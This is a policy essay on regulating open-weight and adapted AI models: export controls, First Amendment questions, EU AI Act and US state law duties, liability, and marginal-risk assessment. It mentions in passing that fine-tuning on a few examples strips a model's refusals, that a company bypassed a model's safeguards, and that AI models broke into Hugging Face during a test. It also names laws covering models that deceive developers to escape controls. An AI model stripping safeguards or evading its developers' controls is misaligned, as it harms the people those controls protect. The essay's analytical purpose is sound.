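In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled advanced chips and created a control-list entry for model weights, 4E091. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the entry would at first cover closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Later training counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale. A company that bought a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 more would therefore have crossed the threshold.

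Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that officials would have presumed approval for exports to a group of allied countries and refusal for exports anywhere else. Companies headquartered in the United States or those allied countries could have used a licence exception for most destinations. The entry also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, and BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) specified that those weights stayed controlled after fine-tuning or compression.

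The rule left out open weights because, as ArentFox Schiff explains, published technology and software are not subject to the regulations. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they were above the threshold. This exemption makes sense because there is little point in guarding a model when people can download a better one free. Oddly, though, a developer would have needed a licence, which officials expected to refuse, to send its weights privately to one Brazilian laboratory, but the entry would no longer have covered the same file once the developer had posted it publicly.

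The rule never took effect in practice. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't formally remove the rule until November 2026, as part of its new rule on remote access to chips. The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but he relied on other provisions.

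The administration has been reluctant to restrict American open models. In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, indicated that the administration opposed export controls on them (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025). A year later, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that they were also exempt from the voluntary review of new models. If so, the review leaves out the models that nobody can fix after release, while covering hosted models, which their makers can still patch or switch off.

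### Where a control could still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that many people have to pass through and that a government can regulate. A public model has a few such stages between its training and its use.

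Export controls suit chips far better than files, because chips are physical, expensive and sold to known buyers. The Diffusion Rule also treated it as a red flag if a cloud company was helping certain foreign customers train a model on the control list, and the company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. However, limiting computing power slows the development of tutoring models as well as hacking models, and it hasn't stopped Chinese companies from producing the leading open models. Michael Schiffer wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that such controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

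Export controls can be applied most precisely just before a model's release, when officials would be dealing with one developer and one file. They could test the file and decide whether to allow its release before any copies existed. This works only for developers the government can regulate.

After release, the remaining points of control are the companies that distribute and run models. In an August 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy points out that most users would get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers. US law can reach all these companies. He wants to outlaw open models that fail safety assessments, and he accepts that this would drive them underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid them.

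A ban like that would keep a failed model out of the homework tutor, but attackers are the most willing to use an underground copy. Some open models are also small enough to run on a personal device, so their users don't need a cloud company. MacCarthy sees facilities outside US jurisdiction as the main enforcement problem and proposes international cooperation, particularly with China.

The last possibility is to treat a model's individual answers as controlled technology, one of the theories raised by the Fable 5 order. An article in Just Security reports tests by the Law Reform Institute that suggest this is a concern for military technology. The theory helps with a hosted model, because its owner can block the answer. It doesn't help when someone in Brazil runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because the answer never crosses a border and no company sees it.

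### Would a licence to publish weights violate free speech?

Requiring a licence before a developer releases a model's weights raises problems under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get permission before they publish.

US courts have applied the First Amendment to export controls before. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, share the source code for an encryption algorithm or the paper describing it. He sued and won in a district court, which held that both were speech, according to an essay in Lawfare. The essay nevertheless argues that distributing model weights generally isn't protected, because programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, whereas nobody could learn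 much by reading a list of several billion weights.

Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny. The government would then have to prove a compelling interest and show that it had drawn the rule narrowly. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases the case for protection on Americans' right to receive information whatever its source and on AI companies' right to editorial control over their training data, aims and guardrails.

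Barthold's argument is stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. A licence that depended on whether the tutor could write exploits would regulate what the tutor can do, regardless of the views it expressed. But answers and weights are hard to separate completely, because a person who can't obtain the weights also can't receive the answers the model would have given them in private.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even so. This is sensible, since a court could strike down a system without them at the first challenge. An obvious model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case.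 The Court also required a prompt ruling from a judge.

For form C, officials might have 30 days to test the exact file that the maker planned to release. They would then have to approve it or show a judge that someone could retrain the tutor to do a specified kind of serious harm. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had none of these features. The file would have to stay private until the judge ruled, because a ruling for the officials would achieve nothing if the maker had already published the file. Courts would want that period to be short.

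Opponents also doubt that licensing would be practical. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that export controls would force developers to check who downloads their models, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. That is true if each recipient needs a licence. A single decision before release would avoid both problems, because a model that passed would need no checks on its users and one that failed would be unavailable to Americans too. But that decision would really be a licence to publish rather than an export control, and would raise the constitutional difficulties of such a licence.

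### How far behind are the open models?

Export lawyers say an item has foreign availability when buyers can get a comparable one from another country. Domestic companies then lose business under a national control that doesn't keep the item from anyone. Whether open-weight models create foreign availability depends on how far they trail the best closed models and on who makes them.

Uren (2026) describes a July comparison in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, in which AISI compared the hacking abilities of Chinese open models from mid-April with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. Epoch AI later estimated the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) uses general benchmark scores and compares open models only with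 publicly available closed ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | Chinese models from mid-April | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | Leading open models | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon's Ergo (best American) | About 6 months |

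The two hacking estimates are close, and both are longer than Raschka's figure for the best open model. Open models may be weaker at hacking than their general scores suggest, but the estimates' dates and methods differ too much to be sure. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should use the hacking figures. None of these estimates measures how long it takes before criminals do more damage, which also depends on the criminals' skill and their victims' defences.

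Because of these lags, the Diffusion Rule would also have controlled any particular model only briefly, since it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. If officials had judged strength by general benchmark scores, a new leading model would now stay controlled for about three months.

### What would an American control gain?

Stopping an American company from releasing an ordinary open model would currently gain very little. Raschka estimates that Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if the government had blocked Ergo, an attacker could have downloaded a stronger Chinese model.

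Export controls would matter much more if an American company were about to publish weights as capable as those of the best closed models. Blocking that release could keep the extra hacking ability from the public for about half a year. Controls might also matter more for specialised models, because a biological design model might have no foreign equivalent even when general chatbots do.

An American export control can't stop Chinese weights from reaching Americans, because that is an import. According to Chinmayi Sharma in Lawfare (September 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and the Trump administration was considering putting the company on the Entity List. That list restricts exports to the companies named on it, so it could make chips harder for Moonshot to get, but it wouldn't remove existing copies of Kimi. The administration was also considering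 an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

The public case for these measures was mostly about theft. Uren reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Such distillation may justify trade sanctions, but it has little to do with latent capabilities, since a Chinese model trained without American help would be just as easy to misuse. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) likewise writes that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. His opposition to a ban is more credible because he runs Anthropic, which competes with open models. He calls open models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

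Restrictions could also push foreign customers towards models that the US government can't influence. Schiffer expects this if the United States shuts down its own open models. The June order had already given competitors a selling point. An article in Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would prefer the United States to develop safer open models of its own. Safer models might attract ordinary businesses, but an attacker would still choose whichever model was easiest to misuse.

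China is in a better position to restrict Chinese weights, and it may do so. Uren cites reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open models, and he doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control, since Xi Jinping called for both in a speech in July. If China did restrict its best models, American export controls would become much more valuable, because the best remaining open models might be American.

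### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Supporters of controls reply that even a short delay helps defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first, because if both have the same model, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

There is some evidence that defenders can use the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving security firms early access to their strongest hacking models so that the firms can look for flaws in widely used software. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days, and according to Uren's newsletter, AI tools probably found them. If defenders fix a flaw during the delay, a later open model can't exploit it on an updated computer. A hospital that takes a year to install updates benefits much less from a six-month delay.

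Some defenders also depend on open models. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own hardware. Hugging Face says the model helped it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. The International Center for Law & Economics wants policymakers to preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

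Vetted access to a less restricted hosted model, as with Mythos 5, would have solved part of Hugging Face's problem, but the company would still have had to send its data elsewhere. The case is a good argument against banning open models in general, but a weaker one against delaying the few that are far ahead of anything already available, because Hugging Face managed with a model well behind the frontier.

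The argument for delay is also weaker for biology than for software. Software companies can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days, but a few months is very little time to prepare for a new virus.

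## Who answers for an adapted model under AI law?

The company that trains a general model is usually responsible for the model's dangerous abilities, while a company that adapts the model is usually responsible only for its own product. That second company also takes on duties for the model if it uses enough computing power to adapt it, but stripping a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that amount. Under liability law, responsibility depends instead on whether the change made the product riskier.

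### A definition that disregarded safeguards

The legal definition that dealt most directly with latent capabilities is no longer in force. President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The definition covered models that people could easily modify to reach this level, and models that already had the ability, "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against its use.

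This wording is a useful template for future laws because a company could not remove its model from the category by training it to refuse or by adding a classifier. If the model under the homework tutor could write exploits, it would have been in the category in all three forms of the product. Officials could also have asked about the model without first deciding whether its safeguards were good enough, which is hard to judge before seeing test results.

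The order was less clear about adapted models. It required reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models, but a firm with ten employees that fine-tuned one may not have counted as "developing" it. The order's definition described danger in terms of a model's abilities, but the reporting duties were narrower and depended on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, they applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

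President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Outsiders can't compare the order's definition with the threshold in his voluntary review of new models because that threshold is classified.

### The EU's duties on models and products

The EU AI Act regulates a general-purpose model and the product built on it separately. The European Commission says anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

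Providers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which means roughly that it is as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, although a provider can argue otherwise and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The provider must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some ordinary duties unless the model poses systemic risk. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a guide to the law, cites an estimate that 11 companies worldwide had models above the threshold in April 2025.

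These systemic-risk duties are the part of the Act best suited to latent capabilities. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must assess the hacking ability of the model underlying the tutor, even if the tutor always refuses to use it.

The product duties depend on what a product is for and are heaviest for "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating what students have learned. A tutor that marks essays for schools would probably be high-risk, while one that only explains fractions at home probably would not. The provider of a high-risk product must manage the risks of its intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended uses that the provider could expect from the way people behave. It is plainly foreseeable that a pupil will get the tutor to write an essay, but less foreseeable that a stranger will get it to write an exploit, at least until someone publishes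 a jailbreak that works on the underlying model.

However, the tutor would be high-risk because bad marking can harm a pupil's education, not because it could be used for hacking. A recipe app built on the same model would have none of these high-risk duties, even if it were just as easy to misuse.

### When an adapter becomes responsible for the model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out when a downstream modifier, a company that changes someone else's model, becomes a model provider itself. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third as much computing as it took to train the original model.

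For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations,

which is nearly 80,000 times less than the threshold. The table applies the same formula to other amounts of retraining for this model. The first row assumes ten examples of 500 tokens each, shown to the model five times, and the third uses as many tokens as the longest attack on the biology-filtered models described earlier.

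| Retraining | Tokens processed | Operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 25,000 | 1.05 × 10^16 | About 320 million |
| A modest fine-tuning run | 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 | About 79,000 |
| A long attack on a filtered model | 300 million | 1.3 × 10^20 | About 26,000 |
| Enough to reach the threshold | 7.9 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | At the threshold |

Fine-tuning on ten examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals, and no plausible adjustment to the fraction would catch a change that small. Even if the Commission lowered the fraction from one third to one thousandth, the threshold would be more than 200 times the compute used in the modest fine-tuning run.

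A modifier may not know how much computing the original developer used. For this case, law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, describes fallback thresholds of a third of 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Even the lower threshold is about 800 times what the modest run would use.

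The indicative threshold is one third of the computing used to train the original model, so it rises with larger models. If the original model took 10^26 operations, a modifier could add 3 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. That is three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model is among the most advanced in the world, and far more retraining than most companies can afford.

### Is the high threshold a mistake?

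The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a model maker's duties. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. Those businesses buy one and adjust it. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten examples would also cover every school, law firm and hobbyist who fine-tuned anything. There could easily be thousands of them, compared with the 11 companies above the systemic-risk line in 2025.

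A lower threshold would also work poorly, because teaching an AI tutor long division can take the same amount of computing as teaching it to write exploits. The amount of computing used can reasonably indicate whether someone has built a substantially new model, but not whether a small change is dangerous.

The Commission's best defence is that the original provider stays responsible. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's AI Office assumed in an April 2025 draft that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. This assumption makes sense if the original provider has already measured the model's risk without safeguards, because removing the model's refusals then exposes an ability that the provider has included in its assessment. Otherwise, it seems inconsistent with the fine-tuning experiments, some of which researchers had published in 2023.

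The defence is weaker when a modifier adds something the original provider didn't account for. For example, a biology company might fine-tune a model on the virology papers that the original provider had filtered out, or connect it to laboratory tools. The defence also assumes that the original provider tested its model thoroughly enough to see what retraining could recover. If that provider released the weights, it may be legally responsible for the danger but unable to do anything about a retrained copy.

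The Commission has some room to act against small but dangerous changes because the one-third threshold is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) stresses that the Commission will assess significant changes case by case. A modifier that deliberately restored a model's ability to help with bioweapons would have changed its capabilities in any normal sense. Yet the Commission tells companies in its own questions and answers that they become providers "specifically" when they pass one third. A modifier accused of breaking the rules while below that threshold would quote this passage. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter.

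Even above the threshold, the duties are light. The Commission says a modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. The April draft would have given modifiers of systemic-risk models fuller duties once they passed the threshold.

The rules differ for a company that fine-tunes its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that any later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model, however much computing it uses. The developer of form A therefore can't treat its tutor as a new, harmless model. The duties that applied to the original model still apply, and the developer has to keep its documentation up to date.

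### California and New York

The two main American state laws also focus on the companies that train the largest models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer.

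A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used that much computing on the model, or intends to. If the small education firm uses only 10^20 operations to fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the adapted model is arguably still a frontier model, but the firm isn't a frontier developer. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that New York's law leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models.

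A frontier developer must publish a short report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenues above $500 million, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a version is modified enough to need a new report. A developer that turned its own model into a tutor would therefore largely decide for itself whether the tutor needed a new report. New York's Department of Financial Services could set a firmer rule, since the amended law gives it broad powers to write regulations.

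The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of the danger in the tutor's hacking ability. Both laws require a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help from the model is enough for biological weapons, but for cyberattacks the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal got a working exploit from the tutor and used it to attack a hospital themselves, the attack would probably not fit the cyberattack category, however much the tutor had contributed.

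The reporting rules also don't cover most jailbreaks. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York, but an incident generally counts only if someone has already been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls. Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards probably would not have been reportable under either law, although it led the federal government to restrict the model worldwide.

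The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further by covering distilled models, but legislators dropped them from the final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A distilled model can acquire dangerous abilities with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so dropping them removed one of the few provisions that did not depend on a model's own computing total.

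California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need more legislation. Open-weight models are now about half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking, so a small company can already adapt a model that would have been at the frontier in the spring.

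### Liability depends on risk, not computing

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, has a test that suits adapted models much better. It lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. Software, including AI and online software, counts as a product.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, is treated as its manufacturer. Where EU or national safety rules already define a substantial modification, courts use that definition. Otherwise, the modification must meet two conditions:

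- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk

Under this test, ten training examples could matter more than a trillion tokens. A company that sold a version of the tutor with its refusals removed would have increased the risk, regardless of how much computing it used. The first condition is less straightforward, because if the original developer had predicted in its risk assessment that customers would remove the refusals, the modifier could argue that the change was foreseen and so was not substantial. This seems perverse, since it would penalize the developer for its honesty, although the modifier might still be liable as the manufacturer of its own finished product.

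The directive also lets a modifier escape liability by showing that the defect lay in a part it did not affect. The maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product. A third party's involvement does not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a hacker's crime would not automatically excuse the manufacturer of a defective AI tutor.

But the directive covers only a limited set of harms, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. If an attack shut down a hospital, a patient injured as a result could bring a claim, but the hospital could not recover its business losses. The patient would have to show that the tutor was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which would be difficult if the attacker had used several tools and left few traces. Developers could also argue that the harm came from information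 in an answer, which the directive does not treat as a product.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who posted a retrained model would therefore usually not be liable under it, but a company that built a paid product on that model would be liable for the product.

### What applies in December 2026

Several of these rules have only just begun to apply or have yet to start. The EU has also amended the AI Act, postponing the high-risk duties, including those for education, shortly before most of them were due to start. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

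| Law | When an adapter becomes responsible | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | After a significant change, indicated by use of more than a third of the original computing | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk product duties | When it sells a high-risk product under its own name | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other regulated products |
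| California's SB 53 | When it has itself used more than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | After a substantial modification that increases or changes the risk | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The EU has therefore delayed the high-risk duties that a small tutoring firm might face, but not the duties on the company that trained the model. For latent capabilities, this does less damage than delaying the model duties would, because only the model duties require anyone to look for dangerous abilities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role. The Commission had proposed that the Office alone should supervise most products whose provider also made the underlying model. Under that proposal,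 one body would supervise both the model and the product in form A, while form B would still have a separate supervisor for each.

The US federal government opposes the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's law remains binding unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

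*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a July House bill with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a frontier developer's work when a catastrophe is imminent, which would provide a clearer legal basis for an emergency shutdown than the export rules used against Fable 5. But the House bill, like the state laws, focuses on frontier developers, so it would probably do little about a small company that retrains someone else's model.

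### The homework tutor in form B

In form B, a small firm builds its tutor on another company's hosted model. If the model is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the model's developer must assess and reduce its dangerous abilities. The firm is responsible for the tutor as a product, and will have high-risk duties from December 2027 if the tutor marks pupils' work for schools. Fine-tuning on long division will not make the firm a model provider, and neither American state law applies to the firm.

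This allocation is mostly sensible because the developer has the weights, the logs and the specialist testers. The Act also partly closes the knowledge gap between the two companies by requiring the developer to give the firm documentation without waiting for a request. The Commission's list of contents covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data. It doesn't specifically mention the results of dangerous-capability tests, so the firm could receive complete documentation and still not learn that its tutor's model can write exploits.

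The AI Act is weakest where fine-tuning damages a model's safeguards by accident. The long-division examples might, for instance, make the tutor less likely to refuse harmful requests. The firm that chose the examples has no duty to test the model for dangerous abilities. That duty falls on the developer, which did not choose them. The developer's obligation to reduce systemic risk should arguably extend to the fine-tuning service it sells, because it can test each customer's version before serving it. A regulator could confirm this expressly. The firm could still be liable under the revised directive if the damaged tutor injured a pupil, even though its AI Act duties are light.

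### The homework tutor in form C

In form C, the maker publishes the tutor's weights. If the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the maker has the full systemic-risk duties in the EU even though the download is free. Under California's law, publishing weights counts as deployment because the term includes making a model available for modification or copying. A large frontier developer would therefore have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk before or when it releases the weights.

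After that, the law assigns little responsibility. Suppose a company downloads the tutor, removes its refusals with ten examples and sells it in Europe as a tool for attacking networks. Removing the refusals took about three billionths of the computing that would suggest the company had become a model provider. A hacking tool isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the company falls far short of being a frontier developer in California or New York. Criminal law might apply if prosecutors could prove that the company meant to help people break into computers, and liability law might apply once someone was hurt. But none of the AI laws would require the company to test the tool or tell anyone what it had changed.

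A harmless company could have much heavier duties. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer keeps the model duties unless it explicitly excludes the EU market. If the licence for form C did that, and a ten-person firm built a tutor on the weights and sold it in France, the firm would count as the model's provider under the guidelines. It would have to evaluate and secure a model it did not train, even though it had not changed the weights. The company that stripped the refusals from a model licensed for Europe would have no such duty.

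## Should regulators judge the product or the model underneath?

Regulators should judge the product for the harms of its ordinary use, such as teaching pupils false information, and the underlying model for the few severe harms unrelated to the product's purpose. How they should judge the model is less clear. They could assess the most harmful things people can make it do, how much work it takes to recover a dangerous ability, or who is allowed to use which abilities. Each approach has defenders, but others think regulators should mostly leave the model alone and look at its uses.

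### Judging by intended use

A general model has no single purpose, so a regulator has no obvious standard to test it against. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules for such models end up broad but shallow. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and each use raises different concerns. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and the computing used to train it, so regulators fall back on those features, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm.

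*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also favours regulating uses and sorting them into two tiers. In high-risk fields, a person would have to stay involved, while low-risk uses would need only disclaimers and information. A tutor that explains fractions at home would probably be in the lower tier.

Wang and colleagues also warn that companies can avoid technical rules by changing their methods. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be just as risky.

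A regulator judging a homework tutor app by its use would measure how well it teaches, what mistakes it makes and how pupils misuse it, none of which requires access to the model's weights. But these measurements would not show whether the app could write an exploit, and its educational purpose would not deter a criminal from using it to write one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds that enforcing rules on individual application developers might miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over the technology.

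Wang and colleagues partly accept this objection. They would allow technical rules for models as a last resort, if three conditions hold:

- rules about uses and consequences are impractical for the risk in question
- the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs

They suggest that engineered pandemics might qualify. They also propose that regulators examine every step between a harmful idea and the harm, and strengthen whichever barriers still work. For example, a rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders would apply whichever model the attacker had used, including a downloaded one.

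No rule about models has that advantage, but the advantage depends on the attacker needing something physical. A hacker needs little beyond a computer, and as CSIS points out, entire cyber operations take place online. Judging by use therefore works least well for hacking, which is also the area with the strongest evidence of dangerous ability.

### Judging by the worst people can make the model do

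Tse and colleagues would assess open-weight models by the worst case, meaning the most capability that a well-resourced organisation could get from the weights by fine-tuning. They think regulators can assess a hosted model as its provider runs it, with safeguards in place. They would also set the danger threshold lower for open weights.

Potential misusers can be divided into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A release reaches all four at once, so it has to be judged by what the most capable group could do with it.

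A regulator would have to measure the tutor's best performance on dangerous tasks after someone had fine-tuned it, edited its weights and given it tools. Few developers have practice at this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of this kind. It cites only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. It also says that nobody has settled which modifications a worst-case test should include.

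A model's certification may also go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop leading models instead. It notes that thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, and that future models may keep adjusting their weights after release. Supervising the company would help with a hosted tutor, which the company can change every week. It would do little about a downloaded copy, because nobody supervises the people who retrain it.

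A more basic objection is that, with enough effort, someone could make almost any good programming model do something dangerous. If regulators failed every such model, they would have to block many useful products. Defenders of the worst-case approach reply that the examiner should count only the danger a product adds.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the additional harm that a model makes possible compared with the tools people already have. It is the standard in the US government's guidance on misuse, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its simplest form:

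marginal risk = expected harm with the product − expected harm with the best existing alternatives

The answer depends on who uses the product. Suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with existing tools and a 2% chance with the tutor, while an expert's chance rises from 60% to 62%. Both chances rise by about two percentage points, but if 10,000 novices and 50 experts each tried once, the tutor would add about 190 successful attacks by novices and one by an expert. These figures are invented, and a regulator would struggle to estimate the real ones, but they show why CSIS wants separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states.

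Marginal risk also gives regulators a reason to leave most open models alone. Tse and colleagues would require only simplified evaluation for releases well below the frontier, and would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

The standard has a weakness when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a regulator allowed any model that raised a novice's chance of success by no more than a tenth, eight successive releases could all pass and together more than double that chance, from 2% to about 4.3% (2 × 1.1⁸). Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A regulator could also compare every release with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in January 2026, and investigate when the total increase grew too large.

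Small studies can also make marginal risk look like zero. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described an early OpenAI experiment in which experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of bioweapons planning, though the gains were not statistically significant. GPT-4 may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect a real one. None of the early studies had tested a model deliberately trained on virology papers. Before accepting a study as evidence that a product adds no risk, a regulator should ask how large an effect the study could have missed.

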